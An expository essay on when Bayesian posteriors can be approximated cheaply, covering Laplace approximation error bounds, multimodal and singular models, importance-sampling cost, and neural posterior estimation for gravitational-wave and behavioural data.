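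The Laplace approximation fails for Beta(1, 6), the posterior that results from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), when five patients take the drug and none recovers. The approximation assumes that the density is flat at its peak, but this density, 6(1 − θ)⁵, peaks at θ = 0 and falls steeply from there. Applying the approximation anyway gives a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.45, which puts half its probability on negative success rates. Its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.64. If we keep only the part between 0 and 1 and rescale its probability to total 1, the probability of a success rate above 50% is about 24%, compared with 1.6% under the exact posterior.

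More data of the same kind make the approximation worse. After 500 patients without a recovery, the true posterior is about 1/500 wide but the Gaussian is about 1/√500 wide, and the distance between them rises to 0.91.

The Laplace approximation works better on the log-odds scale, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), where the edge at zero moves to minus infinity and Beta(1, 6) has an ordinary rounded peak. It then puts the probability of a success rate above 50% at 4.9%, which is still three times too high but far better than before. How well a few summary numbers describe a posterior therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

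### How much data is enough?

When a model has many parameters, what matters is how n compares with d. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proved that the total variation distance between a posterior and its Laplace approximation is at most

δ · d / √(2n)

plus a term that is usually negligible, if n is large enough and minus the log posterior is convex, which rules out separate peaks. The factor δ measures how quickly the curvature changes near the peak and depends on the model. If δ is 1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 takes 200d² observations. That is 20,000 observations for 10 parameters and 2 million for 100.

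Earlier proofs required n to be much larger than d³. In *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023), Katsevich showed that this requirement cannot in general fall below d². In logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, the error is of order d/√n, although the full proof covers only an idealized posterior and the evidence for real samples is numerical. The main part of the error comes from the posterior's asymmetry. Her formula for this part gives 0.048 for Beta(9, 21), close to the actual 0.051, although her theorem doesn't strictly cover a parameter confined between 0 and 1.

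So n must greatly exceed d² when the log-likelihood is not quadratic, the data determine most parameters better than the prior does, and the answer has to be a plain Gaussian. If any of these conditions is absent, less data can be enough:

- In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian for any n. With other suitable priors, Katsevich notes, n only has to be much larger than d.
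- A strong prior can reduce the number of parameters that count. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, replaces d by an *effective dimension*, which stays small if the prior largely settles most of the parameters. His bound requires n to exceed the cube of this number. With 1,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 10, the cube is 1,000, whereas d² is a million.
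- Corrections can replace the plain Gaussian. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, bend a Gaussian with explicit polynomials, and the error of their L-th approximation is of order d(d/n)ᴸ. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 observations, n is only a tenth of d². Ignoring constants, this formula gives a useless 10 for L = 1, but 0.1 for L = 2 and 0.001 for L = 3.

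In *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025) combine their two lines of work in one bound that users can adapt to their problem. They apply it to a simplified medical imaging problem, in which a picture is reconstructed from blurred measurements. Under mild assumptions about the blur and the prior, the error shrinks as measurements accumulate, however many parameters describe the picture. This depends on the prior staying influential. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) points out that if the prior is fixed and n keeps growing, the effective dimension approaches d.

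Some models need more than d² observations. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) stresses that the threshold varies between models and mentions one that probably needs more than d³.

### When the posterior is not a bell curve

The Laplace approximation can miss most of a posterior that has separate peaks, because it fits a Gaussian only to the highest one. Suppose one peak is twice as high as another but only a quarter as wide. The probability under a peak is roughly proportional to its height times its width, so the higher peak contains about a third of the total. The approximation describes that peak accurately but misses the other two thirds. More data don't always help. If an instrument measures only θ², then θ = 2 and θ = −2 predict the same readings, and further readings just make both peaks narrower.

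When clusters are interchangeable, renumbering them gives an equivalent peak in the posterior. The two-cluster test by Mittal and colleagues had two such peaks, and a model with ten clusters has 10! = 3,628,800. One peak is enough for queries that don't depend on the numbering, but averaging over all the peaks gives every cluster the same centre.

Sometimes the data cannot identify individual parameters. Suppose y = a·b·x plus noise. The data determine the product ab, but any a and b with that product fit equally well, so the posterior follows a curved ridge. If the true product is zero, the ridge is a cross made of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and the Fisher information has no inverse. Sumio Watanabe calls models with this defect *singular* and developed a theory of their large-sample behavior. They include mixtures, hidden Markov models and neural networks. A query about ab may be easy to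 answer even when a and b separately remain uncertain.

*Sparse data.* A dataset can be large overall and still contain few examples of what matters. In one of Katsevich's results, the task is to estimate the probabilities of d + 1 categories, and the error bound is of order d/√(n·p), where p is the probability of the rarest category. The product n·p is the number of observations expected in that category. A million records are therefore little help if the rarest category has a probability of one in a million. (With extremely sparse data, the prior may settle the query, as the next section explains.)

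These failures rule out one kind of summary, but a network can output other kinds. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes work from 2025 in which transformers learned to sample in context from the posteriors of generalized linear models and latent factor models, with results comparable to those of Monte Carlo and variational methods. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the covariance formula doesn't contain the outputs y, so a network can use totals chosen in advance. Other priors may require a different computation inside the network, because the best total to compute next can depend on the results so far.

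Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, tested how much this difference matters. They compared one-layer and multi-layer networks with the same total number of summary values. Depth made no difference under a Gaussian prior. This doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, because Raj and Reddy's inputs were uncorrelated and plentiful, so there was no difficult matrix to invert.

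Raj and Reddy also used a prior with 256 possible sets of weights, arranged as the ends of a branching tree. Deeper networks were more accurate on this prior, because each layer could compute which branch the data favoured and the next could process only that branch. When they replaced an early layer's selection of what to process with the selection it had made for a distant branch, the network's errors increased sharply. Even the deep networks did worse than a simple branch-by-branch procedure.

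Comparing scientific theories involves several of these difficulties at once. Rival theories are almost by definition separate peaks in the posterior, since each has its own parameters and there is often no intermediate theory. Bayes's rule compares them by their *marginal likelihoods*, the probability each gives to the data after averaging over its parameters. Scientists often estimate these with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which Katsevich and Katsevich describe as a popular shortcut based on the Laplace approximation. It multiplies the probability of the data at the best fit by 1/√n once for each parameter.

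The criterion can be far off for the model with the product ab. Suppose a and b have standard normal priors, the noise and the inputs have a typical size of 1, and ab = 0 fits the 10,000 observations best. The criterion's factor is then 1/10,000, while the exact one is about 0.043. The criterion would understate the support for this model by a factor of more than 400, enough to reverse many comparisons.

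Unidentified parameters are probably common in such comparisons, because theories often contain hidden quantities that affect the measurements only in combination. Sparse data are common too, because scientists tend to argue about theories that the existing evidence can't yet distinguish. Interchangeable components are also common but rarely cause trouble, because a theory's predictions don't depend on how its parts are numbered.

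## When does the prior already give the answer?

Evidence that can't distinguish between two theories leaves their probabilities unchanged. A network can then answer correctly by outputting a stored prior and ignoring the context. The average error of this shortcut has a simple formula, but for rare events that average can be tiny even when some answers are seriously wrong.

### The average cost of ignoring the evidence

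Let p(y) be the prior probability of an answer y, and p(y | x) its posterior probability given the evidence x. Averaged over all the evidence that might turn up, the KL divergence from posterior to prior is

Σₓ p(x) · Σᵧ p(y | x) · ln( p(y | x) / p(y) )

= Σₓ,ᵧ p(x, y) · ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ) = I(X; Y)

The step from the first line to the second uses only the rule that p(x) · p(y | x) = p(x, y). The result, I(X; Y), is the *mutual information* between evidence and answer, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

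Mutual information also equals the average extra log loss from always answering with the prior instead of the posterior. When outcome y follows evidence x, the log loss is −ln p(y) for the prior and −ln p(y | x) for the posterior. The difference is ln( p(y | x) / p(y) ), and its average is the sum above.

To turn this into a bound on probabilities, we apply Pinsker's inequality to each x and average:

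average total variation distance ≤ √( I(X; Y) / 2 )

For example, if the context carries 0.0002 nats of information about the answer, the prior differs from the posterior by at most 1 percentage point on average.

### A test for a rare illness

Suppose 0.1% of people have an illness. A test detects 99% of cases but also comes out positive for 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the results would be as follows.

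| Test result | People | Number ill | Posterior probability of illness | KL divergence from posterior to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,098 | 99 | 9.0% | 0.32 nats |
| Negative | 98,902 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.0009 nats |

The average of the last column, weighted by the number of people, is the mutual information, about 0.0045 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error of the prior answer is at most 0.047, and the actual average is about 0.002. But for the 1.1% of people who test positive, the correct posterior is about 9%, ninety times the prior.

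Answering with the prior must give a low average error when the event is rare. Posterior probabilities average out to the prior, so the increases balance the decreases, and no decrease can be larger than the prior. The average error is therefore always less than twice the prior (0.002 here), even if the test is perfect. For the same reason, at most one person in ninety can have a posterior that is ninety or more times the prior.

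The few large errors can still cause most of the harm. Suppose that missing a case of the illness does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, so a scan is worthwhile when the probability of illness exceeds about 1%. A doctor who relies on a system that always answers 0.1% orders no scans and misses all 100 cases, which is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary scans. A doctor with the correct posteriors scans everyone who tests positive. This leads to 999 unnecessary scans and one missed case, which together are as bad as 1,099 unnecessary scans. The same problem arises with other rare, serious events, such as an AI system's proposed action causing a disaster. A system that always answers "unlikely" gets an excellent average score on such questions but fails in the cases where the answer would change a decision.

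### How log loss and squared error treat this mistake

The training loss affects how strongly a network learns to avoid this failure. The *squared error* is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares four ways of answering in the test example.

| Answer | Average log loss | Average squared error |
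|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.0035 | 0.00091 |
| Always 0.1% (the prior) | 0.0079 | 0.00100 |
| Always one in a million | 0.0138 | 0.00100 |
| Always zero | infinite | 0.00100 |

Ignoring the test more than doubles the log loss but raises the squared error by only about 10%. Squared error is also nearly the same for the three constant answers, because it depends on differences between probabilities, and 0.1% is close to zero. Log loss depends on ratios and has no upper limit, so it heavily penalizes an answer of one in a million each time the illness occurs.

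The gap widens as events get rarer. If the illness affected one person in a million and the test stayed the same, ignoring the result would raise the log loss by 44% and the squared error by 0.01%.

Log loss is therefore the better choice for rare events. But using the test still reduces the loss by at most 0.0045 nats per query, so a network with limited capacity may not learn to use it, just as Gu and colleagues' models didn't learn rare biographies.

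### Why surprising evidence takes more computation

When the prior is not close enough to the posterior, the system has to work out the posterior, and the simplest way is to guess and check. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) describes a procedure called QUERY that draws a case from the prior, keeps it if it matches the evidence, and otherwise tries again. In one example, the case is a random whole number from 1 to 180, and the evidence is that it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. One number in 30 passes this check, so QUERY takes about 30 tries on average, with no upper limit on the number of tries.

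Freer and colleagues intended QUERY as a definition of conditioning and did not expect anyone to run it in this form. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, Roy explains that the running time is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence. In most statistical problems, that probability shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. For example, a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million.

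Importance sampling, the reweighting method that Ko and Domke use to correct a network's answers, makes better use of draws from the prior. It weights each one by how probable the evidence would be in that case. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws it needs is roughly

n ≈ e^L, where L = KL(posterior ‖ prior)

If the logarithm of the ratio between posterior and prior stays close to its average, L, over most of the posterior, then nearly all of the posterior lies on cases that the evidence has made about e^L times more probable. Together these cases had a prior probability of about e^−L, so it takes about e^L draws from the prior to find one of them. That is about 150 draws when L is 5 nats and about 5 × 10⁸ when L is 20 nats.

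With too few draws, the method can give a wrong answer that looks certain. If L is 20 and someone makes 22,000 draws (about e¹⁰), Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem implies that more than 99% of the time, every draw falls in the region where the posterior is at most e¹⁵ times the prior. The method then gives this region a probability of 1, although its true posterior probability may be close to zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging accuracy by the variance estimated from the same draws.

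The e^L rule needs care in cases like the medical test. For a positive result L is 0.32 nats, so by the rule one or two draws should be enough, but only one draw in a thousand from the prior is an ill person. The rule fails because the ratio of posterior to prior probability varies too much between the two outcomes. The positive result makes illness ninety times more probable and health only slightly less probable. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate theorem that replaces the posterior with the posterior restricted to the event. Here that gives L = ln 1,000, or about 1,000 draws, and reducing the typical error to 10% of the correct answer takes about 100,000 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this theorem into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

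### When is conditioning tractable?

The number of draws that reweighting needs depends mainly on how many unknowns the evidence pins down. If a drug's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 beforehand and 3,000 of 10,000 patients recover, the posterior is about 4 nats from the prior, so reweighting needs only about 50 draws to reach the right region. Guess and check would have to reproduce the exact sequence of 10,000 outcomes, which would take more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ tries.

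Reweighting becomes impractical when there are many unknowns and the evidence is precise about each. Suppose ten quantities each have a standard bell curve as their prior, and an instrument measures each one with a noise of 0.1. The mutual information is ½ · ln(1 + 1/0.1²), or 2.3 nats, per quantity. The total is 23 nats, which corresponds to about 10¹⁰ draws, and halving the noise multiplies the number of draws by about 1,000. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how the required number of draws increases as noise falls, prior uncertainty rises or the number of unknowns grows. It uses a stricter measure of accuracy, which always requires at least e^L draws.

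Cameron Freer, Vikash Mansinghka and Daniel Roy studied conditioning by guess and check in a 2010 workshop paper, *When are probabilistic programs probably computationally tractable?* Chatterjee and Diaconis credit them with finding a connection to KL divergence similar to their own. Because the method needs e^L samples, it is tractable only when L grows no faster than a constant multiple of the logarithm of the problem's size. For example, if L is 3 · ln n, where n is the number of observations, it needs n³ samples. A model with a fixed number of well-behaved unknowns meets this condition, because each unknown adds about ½ · ln n nats to L. L usually grows too fast in a model with a new hidden quantity for every observation.

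Choosing among prior draws more cleverly would not help much. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) shows that rejection sampling, the guess-and-check method John von Neumann published in 1951, is essentially optimal for turning draws from one distribution into approximate draws from another. Reducing the work substantially requires using the structure of the problem.

One way to exploit structure is to take in the evidence piece by piece. *Sequential Monte Carlo* reweights N draws by the first piece of evidence, copies those with high weights, drops those with low ones, and moves on to the next piece. Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, showed that after t pieces the total variation distance between the posterior and a draw produced this way is, apart from smaller terms, at most

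βt / (ζN + βt)

Here ζ is the smallest share of the draws that effectively contribute, and β limits how much better any one hidden state can explain the later evidence than the average state does. If β is 3, ζ is 0.5 and there are 20 pieces, about 12,000 draws keep the distance below 0.01. Forty pieces would need only twice as many draws. A limited β is plausible when each state's influence soon fades, as in the weather example. Without such a limit, Huggins and Roy's more general bound can grow exponentially with t. The method also needs t consecutive rounds, and a forward pass may have fewer than t layers.

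No method works for every model. In *On the computability of conditional probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed a pair of random numbers that a computer can generate but whose conditional probabilities no program can compute. The example relies on evidence that can take any value in a continuous range. In the MIRI interview, Roy says that adding smooth noise to such evidence can make conditioning computable. In *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, Roy (2011) adds that it also helps if the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning their order doesn't matter. These results are about whether an algorithm exists, not how fast it is.

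*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves that if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, some posteriors are infeasible for any algorithm to sample from. This holds even with noisy measurements and a prior that a neural network can represent. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the evidence is the function's output and the unknown is its input, computing the posterior amounts to reversing the function.

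A trained network doesn't have to start from the prior, so it can sometimes handle surprising evidence with little computation. In the clinic with independent symptoms, a network adds up 30 contributions to the log odds, which takes no longer when the result is surprising. But it has to learn this rule from more ordinary cases, because evidence with a prior probability of e⁻²⁰ appears on average only 0.2 times in 100 million simulated examples. If reweighting starts from the network's output instead of the prior, L measures the distance from that output to the posterior. Reweighting takes about three draws when that distance is 1 nat, but at 20 nats it takes as many as it would from a prior equally far away.

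### Questions that the record has already settled

For a trained predictor, "prior" could mean the probability before any data at all, or the probability after the whole training record but before the context of one query. Whether the network can ignore the context depends on the probability after training. If D is the record and X the context, the total information about an answer Y splits into two parts:

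I(D, X; Y) = I(D; Y) + I(X; Y | D)

Training handles the first part once, however surprising the record was. Each query adds only the second part, the information in the context that isn't already in the record.

In the drug example from the last section, the prior before any data was Beta(2, 8), with a mean success rate of 20%. Suppose a query's context describes 20 new patients, of whom 12 recovered. Without any other data, the estimate rises to 47%. But if the training record already contains 10,000 similar patients, of whom 3,000 recovered, the context only moves the estimate from 29.99% to 30.05%. A network that answers 30% whatever happened to the 20 patients is then almost exactly right, even though 30% is far from the original prior mean.

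A probability can be settled without being near 0 or 1. If a coin is known from the record to be fair, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, whatever earlier tosses appear in the context.

How much the same evidence changes a probability depends on what the system already knows. Freer and colleagues give the example of a made-up model of 11 diseases and seven symptoms, in which 8% of patients have influenza and 0.3% have meningitis. A fever and a sore neck raise these probabilities to about 48% and 6%. But if a doctor already knows that the patient has meningitis and has ruled out every other disease except influenza, the same symptoms leave the probability of influenza at 9%, close to its prior. It stays low because meningitis already explains the symptoms, an effect known as *explaining away*.

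Knowledge can also make a context more informative. A system can infer much more from a positive test result if it has seen thousands of earlier results than if it has no data on the test's accuracy. More data therefore settles some questions but makes the answers to others depend more on context. A network trained mostly on settled questions may react too little when the context does matter, much as people under-react to data in Dasgupta and colleagues' theory.

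A worst-case calculation is safer than an average for deciding when to rely on a stored answer. If the context is at most r times as probable when the answer is true as when it is false, the answer's probability can rise from π to at most r · π. A positive result in the medical test has r = 99, so it raises a probability of 0.1% to about 9%. If the record leaves a one in 100 million chance that some well-tested claim is false, evidence of the same strength raises that chance to only about one in a million, which is still too small to matter for most purposes. The stored answer is good enough as long as r · π stays below the probability at which someone would act differently, which may be extremely low for very serious events.

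The largest possible r is hard to know because some contexts undermine the record. For example, a context may reveal that someone fabricated the 10,000 patient records, or that all of those patients were adults when the query is about a child. The original prior, or data on other drugs for children, may then be a better starting point than the settled 30%.

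## How well do one-pass answers hold up in real scientific inference?

Scientists use trained networks to compute posteriors from real measurements, such as recordings of colliding black holes or the choices of laboratory mice. For many of these problems, a slower method can compute the same posterior, so researchers can measure how often the network's answer is good enough.

### Training a network on simulations

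*Simulation-based inference* needs a program that imitates the experiment. Given values for the unknown quantities, or parameters, the program produces the kind of data that the instruments would record. To train a network, researchers repeat three steps, often millions of times:

1. Draw parameters θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with these parameters to get a dataset d.
3. Give d to the network, which outputs a distribution q(θ | d), and adjust the network to reduce the log loss, −ln q(θ | d).

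The exact posterior minimizes the average loss, and this kind of training needs no formula for the likelihood. The output is often a *normalizing flow*, a series of reversible steps that turn draws from a bell curve into draws from a more complicated distribution. Because the steps are reversible, the network can calculate the density q(θ | d) at any θ, which some of the checks below require.

### Checking the network on average

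*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing a network with *simulation-based calibration* before giving it any real data. A tester draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, takes perhaps 1,000 draws from the network's posterior for that dataset and counts how many lie below the true value. If the network's posteriors are exact, the true value is one more draw from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. The tester repeats this for a few hundred datasets and checks whether the counts are spread roughly evenly.

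If the network's answers are too narrow, the counts are highest at both ends. When the posterior is a bell curve and the network's answer is half as wide as it should be, 41% of the true values fall outside the answer's central 90% interval.

A network can pass this test without having learned anything from the data. If it always outputs the prior, the true value is still one more draw from that distribution, so the counts are still even. Li and colleagues therefore also check whether the network's estimates follow the true values. They note that ranking the likelihood instead of single parameters usually makes the test more sensitive. Even then, the test pools many simulated datasets, so it can't show whether the answer for one real dataset is right.

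### Checking a single answer

When the likelihood does have a formula, importance sampling can test the answer for a particular dataset. Each draw θᵢ from the network gets a weight

wᵢ = p(d | θᵢ) · p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | d)

and the n weighted draws are worth about as much as

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

independent draws from the true posterior. This number is the *effective sample size*, and n_eff/n is the *sample efficiency*. If the network's answer is exact, all weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%. If four draws have weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 13²/103, or 1.6, because one draw dominates.

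The *Pareto k diagnostic* checks whether a few enormous weights could ruin the average. It fits a standard heavy-tailed curve to the largest weights (the top 134 out of 2,000 draws, for example), and the fitted number k measures how slowly the tail falls off. If k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance. Li and colleagues accept the reweighted answer if k is at most 0.7, because above that the number of draws needed quickly becomes impractical.

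To see how the two diagnostics behave, suppose the true posterior is a bell curve in each parameter, the parameters are independent, and the network's answer has the right centre but the wrong width.

| Width of the network's answer | Efficiency, 1 parameter | Efficiency, 15 parameters | Pareto k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times the correct width | falls towards 0 with more draws | falls towards 0 with more draws | 0.75 |
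| 0.8 times | 83% | 6% | 0.36 |
| 1.1 times | 98% | 80% | below 0 |
| 1.5 times | 83% | 6% | below 0 |
| 2 times | 66% | 0.2% | below 0 |

Small errors multiply across parameters, so efficiency on a problem with 15 parameters can be as low as a few percent even when the error in each parameter is only moderate. Answers that are too wide are safer than answers that are too narrow, because they waste draws but don't let any single weight become enormous.

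Both diagnostics use only the values that the network drew. Suppose a source is equally likely to be in either of two places in the sky, and the network describes one of them perfectly but never draws the other. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, even though half of the posterior is missing. Training with log loss, which minimizes KL(p ‖ q), makes this unlikely, but *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) still states as a condition that the draws must cover the whole posterior. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) adds that a finite set of weighted draws is not an exact sample, even when the check succeeds.

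### Black holes

The LIGO and Virgo detectors record gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes. Physicists infer 15 parameters from each recording, including the black holes' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. They compare the data with a *waveform model*, which predicts the signal for any set of parameters.

DINGO is a neural network that estimates this posterior. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 42 black hole mergers, using two waveform models and 100,000 draws per event. The initial draws typically take less than a minute, and the times below also include computing the importance weights. The cutoff for failure here is an efficiency of 1%, or 1,000 effective draws.

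| Waveform model | Time per event | Median efficiency | Events below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMRPhenomXPHM | under 1 hour | 10.9% | 4 of 42: GW190513, GW190701, GW200129, GW200322 |
| SEOBNRv4PHM | about 10 hours | 4.4% | 8 of 42: GW190517, GW190519, GW191109, GW191204, GW191215, GW200129, GW200220_124850, GW200322 |

Standard samplers would need several months per event for the second waveform model, and their efficiency is often a hundred times lower.

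Only two events failed with both models. GW200129 overlapped with a *glitch*, a burst of noise from the instrument, and both waveform models may describe its strongly wobbling orbit poorly. GW200322 had masses near the lowest in the training data and may have been only a random fluctuation in the noise. Several other events with low efficiency also contained glitches, which the study did not remove.

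Low efficiency alone doesn't show how wrong the network's original answer was. For two events, Dax and colleagues also compared the network's distributions for single parameters with those from a long run of a standard sampler. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. This divergence sets upper and lower limits on the total variation distance. For GW150914, the network's worst parameter had a distance between 0.01 and 0.12. For GW151012, the worst was the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that controls how quickly the signal rises in pitch. Its distance was between 0.08 and 0.33, so at least one probability was off by 8 percentage points or more. After reweighting, no parameter of either event had a distance above 0.07. For most of the 42 events, reweighting changed the network's answer only slightly.

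These answers still involve substantial fresh computation. To produce its draws, DINGO repeatedly re-estimates when the signal reached each detector and shifts the data to match, so it needs more than a single pass. The network also often failed to learn one parameter, the phase of the wave, and returned the prior for it. The researchers instead computed the likelihood at 5,001 possible phases for each draw and chose among them. Computing the phase still takes most of the computing time in DINGO-T1, a newer version described in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025). DINGO-T1 gives its first draws within five seconds and completes the analysis in five to ten minutes.

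Astronomers now combine the fast and slow methods in ordinary research. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) used DINGO for most of its events, which took minutes to produce the first draws and hours to compute the weights. For some of the rest, including events whose posterior reached the edge of the prior, it used a conventional sampler, which takes days to weeks per event.

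### Neutron stars

When neutron stars collide, astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes. The original DINGO could not handle the signals from these collisions, which last minutes instead of seconds. Dax, Green and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* by splitting the problem into easier parts.

A rough value for the chirp mass predicts most of the signal's oscillation, and removing that oscillation lets the program compress the data about a hundredfold. The network receives the compressed data and the rough value, and only has to cover a narrow range of chirp masses around that value. To find the rough value, the program runs the same network on 241 overlapping ranges at once and keeps the best-fitting draw. This search takes less than a second.

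The main analysis estimates 17 parameters in about one second. The network takes 0.37 seconds to produce 50,000 draws, and computing their weights takes another 0.19 seconds. Two other methods, which use machine learning to speed up a conventional sampler, need 21 to 33 minutes for a full analysis. The method did not fail on either of the two real neutron star mergers tested, with an efficiency of 10.8% for GW170817 and 51.3% for GW190425. Efficiency averaged 47% on 10,000 simulated datasets.

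The one-second figure assumes clean data are ready. Removing a glitch, as in GW170817, and estimating the noise both take extra time. A network that covers many noise levels is also less accurate. In one set of simulations, the average efficiency was 71% for a network trained for a single noise level and 22% for one trained on the range of levels in a whole observing run.

Clearer signals can be harder for the network. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated recordings from LISA, a planned space-based detector. The efficiency was 50% for a source with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 87, 12% at about 500 and 0.05% at about 1,000. At the highest ratio, random fluctuations dominated the reweighted result. Precise data make the posterior very narrow, so the same error is larger relative to its width. Dax and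 colleagues saw the same decline in simulations of a future ground-based detector.

### What share of datasets is easy?

The gravitational-wave studies compute weights for every event. To save time, Li and colleagues designed a procedure that goes on to slower methods only when a check fails:

1. The network gives its answer. The program accepts it unless the dataset is more unusual than 95% of the training data, judged by its distance from their average.
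2. For an unusual dataset, the program reweights the network's draws and accepts the result if Pareto k is at most 0.7.
3. If that fails, the program runs a conventional sampler, starting from the network's draws, until 2,048 parallel runs agree with one another.

They tested it on four models. The extreme-value model describes the largest values in a set of measurements, and its test datasets came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The logistic regression had ten parameters, and its test datasets came from the training simulator. The perception model used real data on mice judging visual stimuli, and the decision model used real response times from people taking an online psychology test.

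| Model | Datasets | Network alone | Network with reweighting | Conventional sampler | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

These are the most direct measurements available of how many queries a network can answer in one pass, but the column for the network alone is easy to misread. The first check measures whether a dataset is unusual, not whether the answer is accurate. The logistic regression was tested on the same kind of data as in training, so the check would have accepted about 95% of datasets even if the network's answers had been inaccurate.

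The second stage is more informative because Pareto k tests the answer itself. Of the datasets that reached it, 75% passed for extreme values, 88% for logistic regression, 93% for the mice and 55% for human decisions. Even on unusual data, then, the network's answer was usually close enough for reweighting to correct. Typical datasets should mostly be easier, although in the logistic regression the network did slightly worse on them than on unusual ones.

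Li and colleagues also compared up to 100 accepted answers per model with long runs of a standard sampler. Most were good by their rule of thumb, which requires an average total variation distance below 0.2 for single parameters, but some were poor despite passing the first check. This rule is loose for estimating probabilities, since a distance just under 0.2 allows an error of almost 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend reweighting every answer when work needs higher accuracy.

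In the decision model, the 4.5% of datasets that were hard enough to reach the conventional sampler used 80% of the total computing time, including training. The whole procedure was still about 15 times faster than running that sampler on every dataset. It was over five times faster for extreme values and about 120 times faster for logistic regression.

### Networks that predict without estimating parameters

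A *prior-data fitted network* predicts outcomes without first estimating parameters. Researchers simulate many datasets from many random processes, hide an outcome in each, and train a transformer to predict it from the rest. Under log loss, the best prediction is the average of all the processes' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In the drug example with a Beta(2, 8) prior, a network given 20 outcomes, 7 of them recoveries, should predict a 30% chance that the next patient recovers.

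TabPFN applies this method to tables of data. It takes the rows with known outcomes and a row whose outcome is missing, and predicts the missing outcome without further training on that table.

Polson and colleagues regard these networks and simulation-based inference as the same idea with different outputs. In both, the choice of simulated datasets acts as the prior. If a complicated random program generates those datasets, the likelihood may have no usable formula, and then importance weights can't check an individual prediction. Users can instead hide some known outcomes in their own table and see how well the network predicts them. This check works even if the simulated datasets were unrealistic, but it measures average accuracy over the hidden rows, not the accuracy of an individual prediction.

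Good predictions also don't show what would happen if someone intervened, as Polson and colleagues stress. In hospital records, patients who receive a strong drug may die more often because doctors give it to the sickest. A network can predict those deaths correctly without showing whether the drug helps.

### When the network or the simulator is wrong

In 2022 Joeri Hermans and colleagues warned that simulation-based inference can produce overconfident posteriors, which are too narrow and exclude plausible values. Researchers have since developed several remedies. Li and colleagues list reweighting, changes to the training loss, and corrections applied after training. The self-consistency loss of Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, is a change to the training loss.

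Reweighting requires a likelihood formula, which many simulators lack. Two other checks don't need the formula and can test an answer for a particular dataset. *Posterior simulation-based calibration* repeats the calibration test with parameters and data that resemble the real case. It needs new simulations for each dataset and a network that accepts inputs twice as large, and a wrong answer can still pass. The *local classifier test* trains a second network to distinguish the first network's draws from correct ones. In theory it detects every error, but in practice its results depend heavily on how well the second network is designed and trained.

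Neither reweighting nor a conventional sampler helps if the simulator's likelihood is wrong. Either could recover the right posterior in the extreme-value test because the likelihood there was correct, and the data only came from parameters that were rare in training. Suppose instead that a laboratory scale reads 5 grams too heavy and the simulator is built as if it were accurate. The readings look ordinary, so they pass the test for unusual data. The network gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, so the importance weights are equal and Pareto k is low. A conventional sampler uses the same likelihood, so it gives the same wrong estimate of the object's weight.

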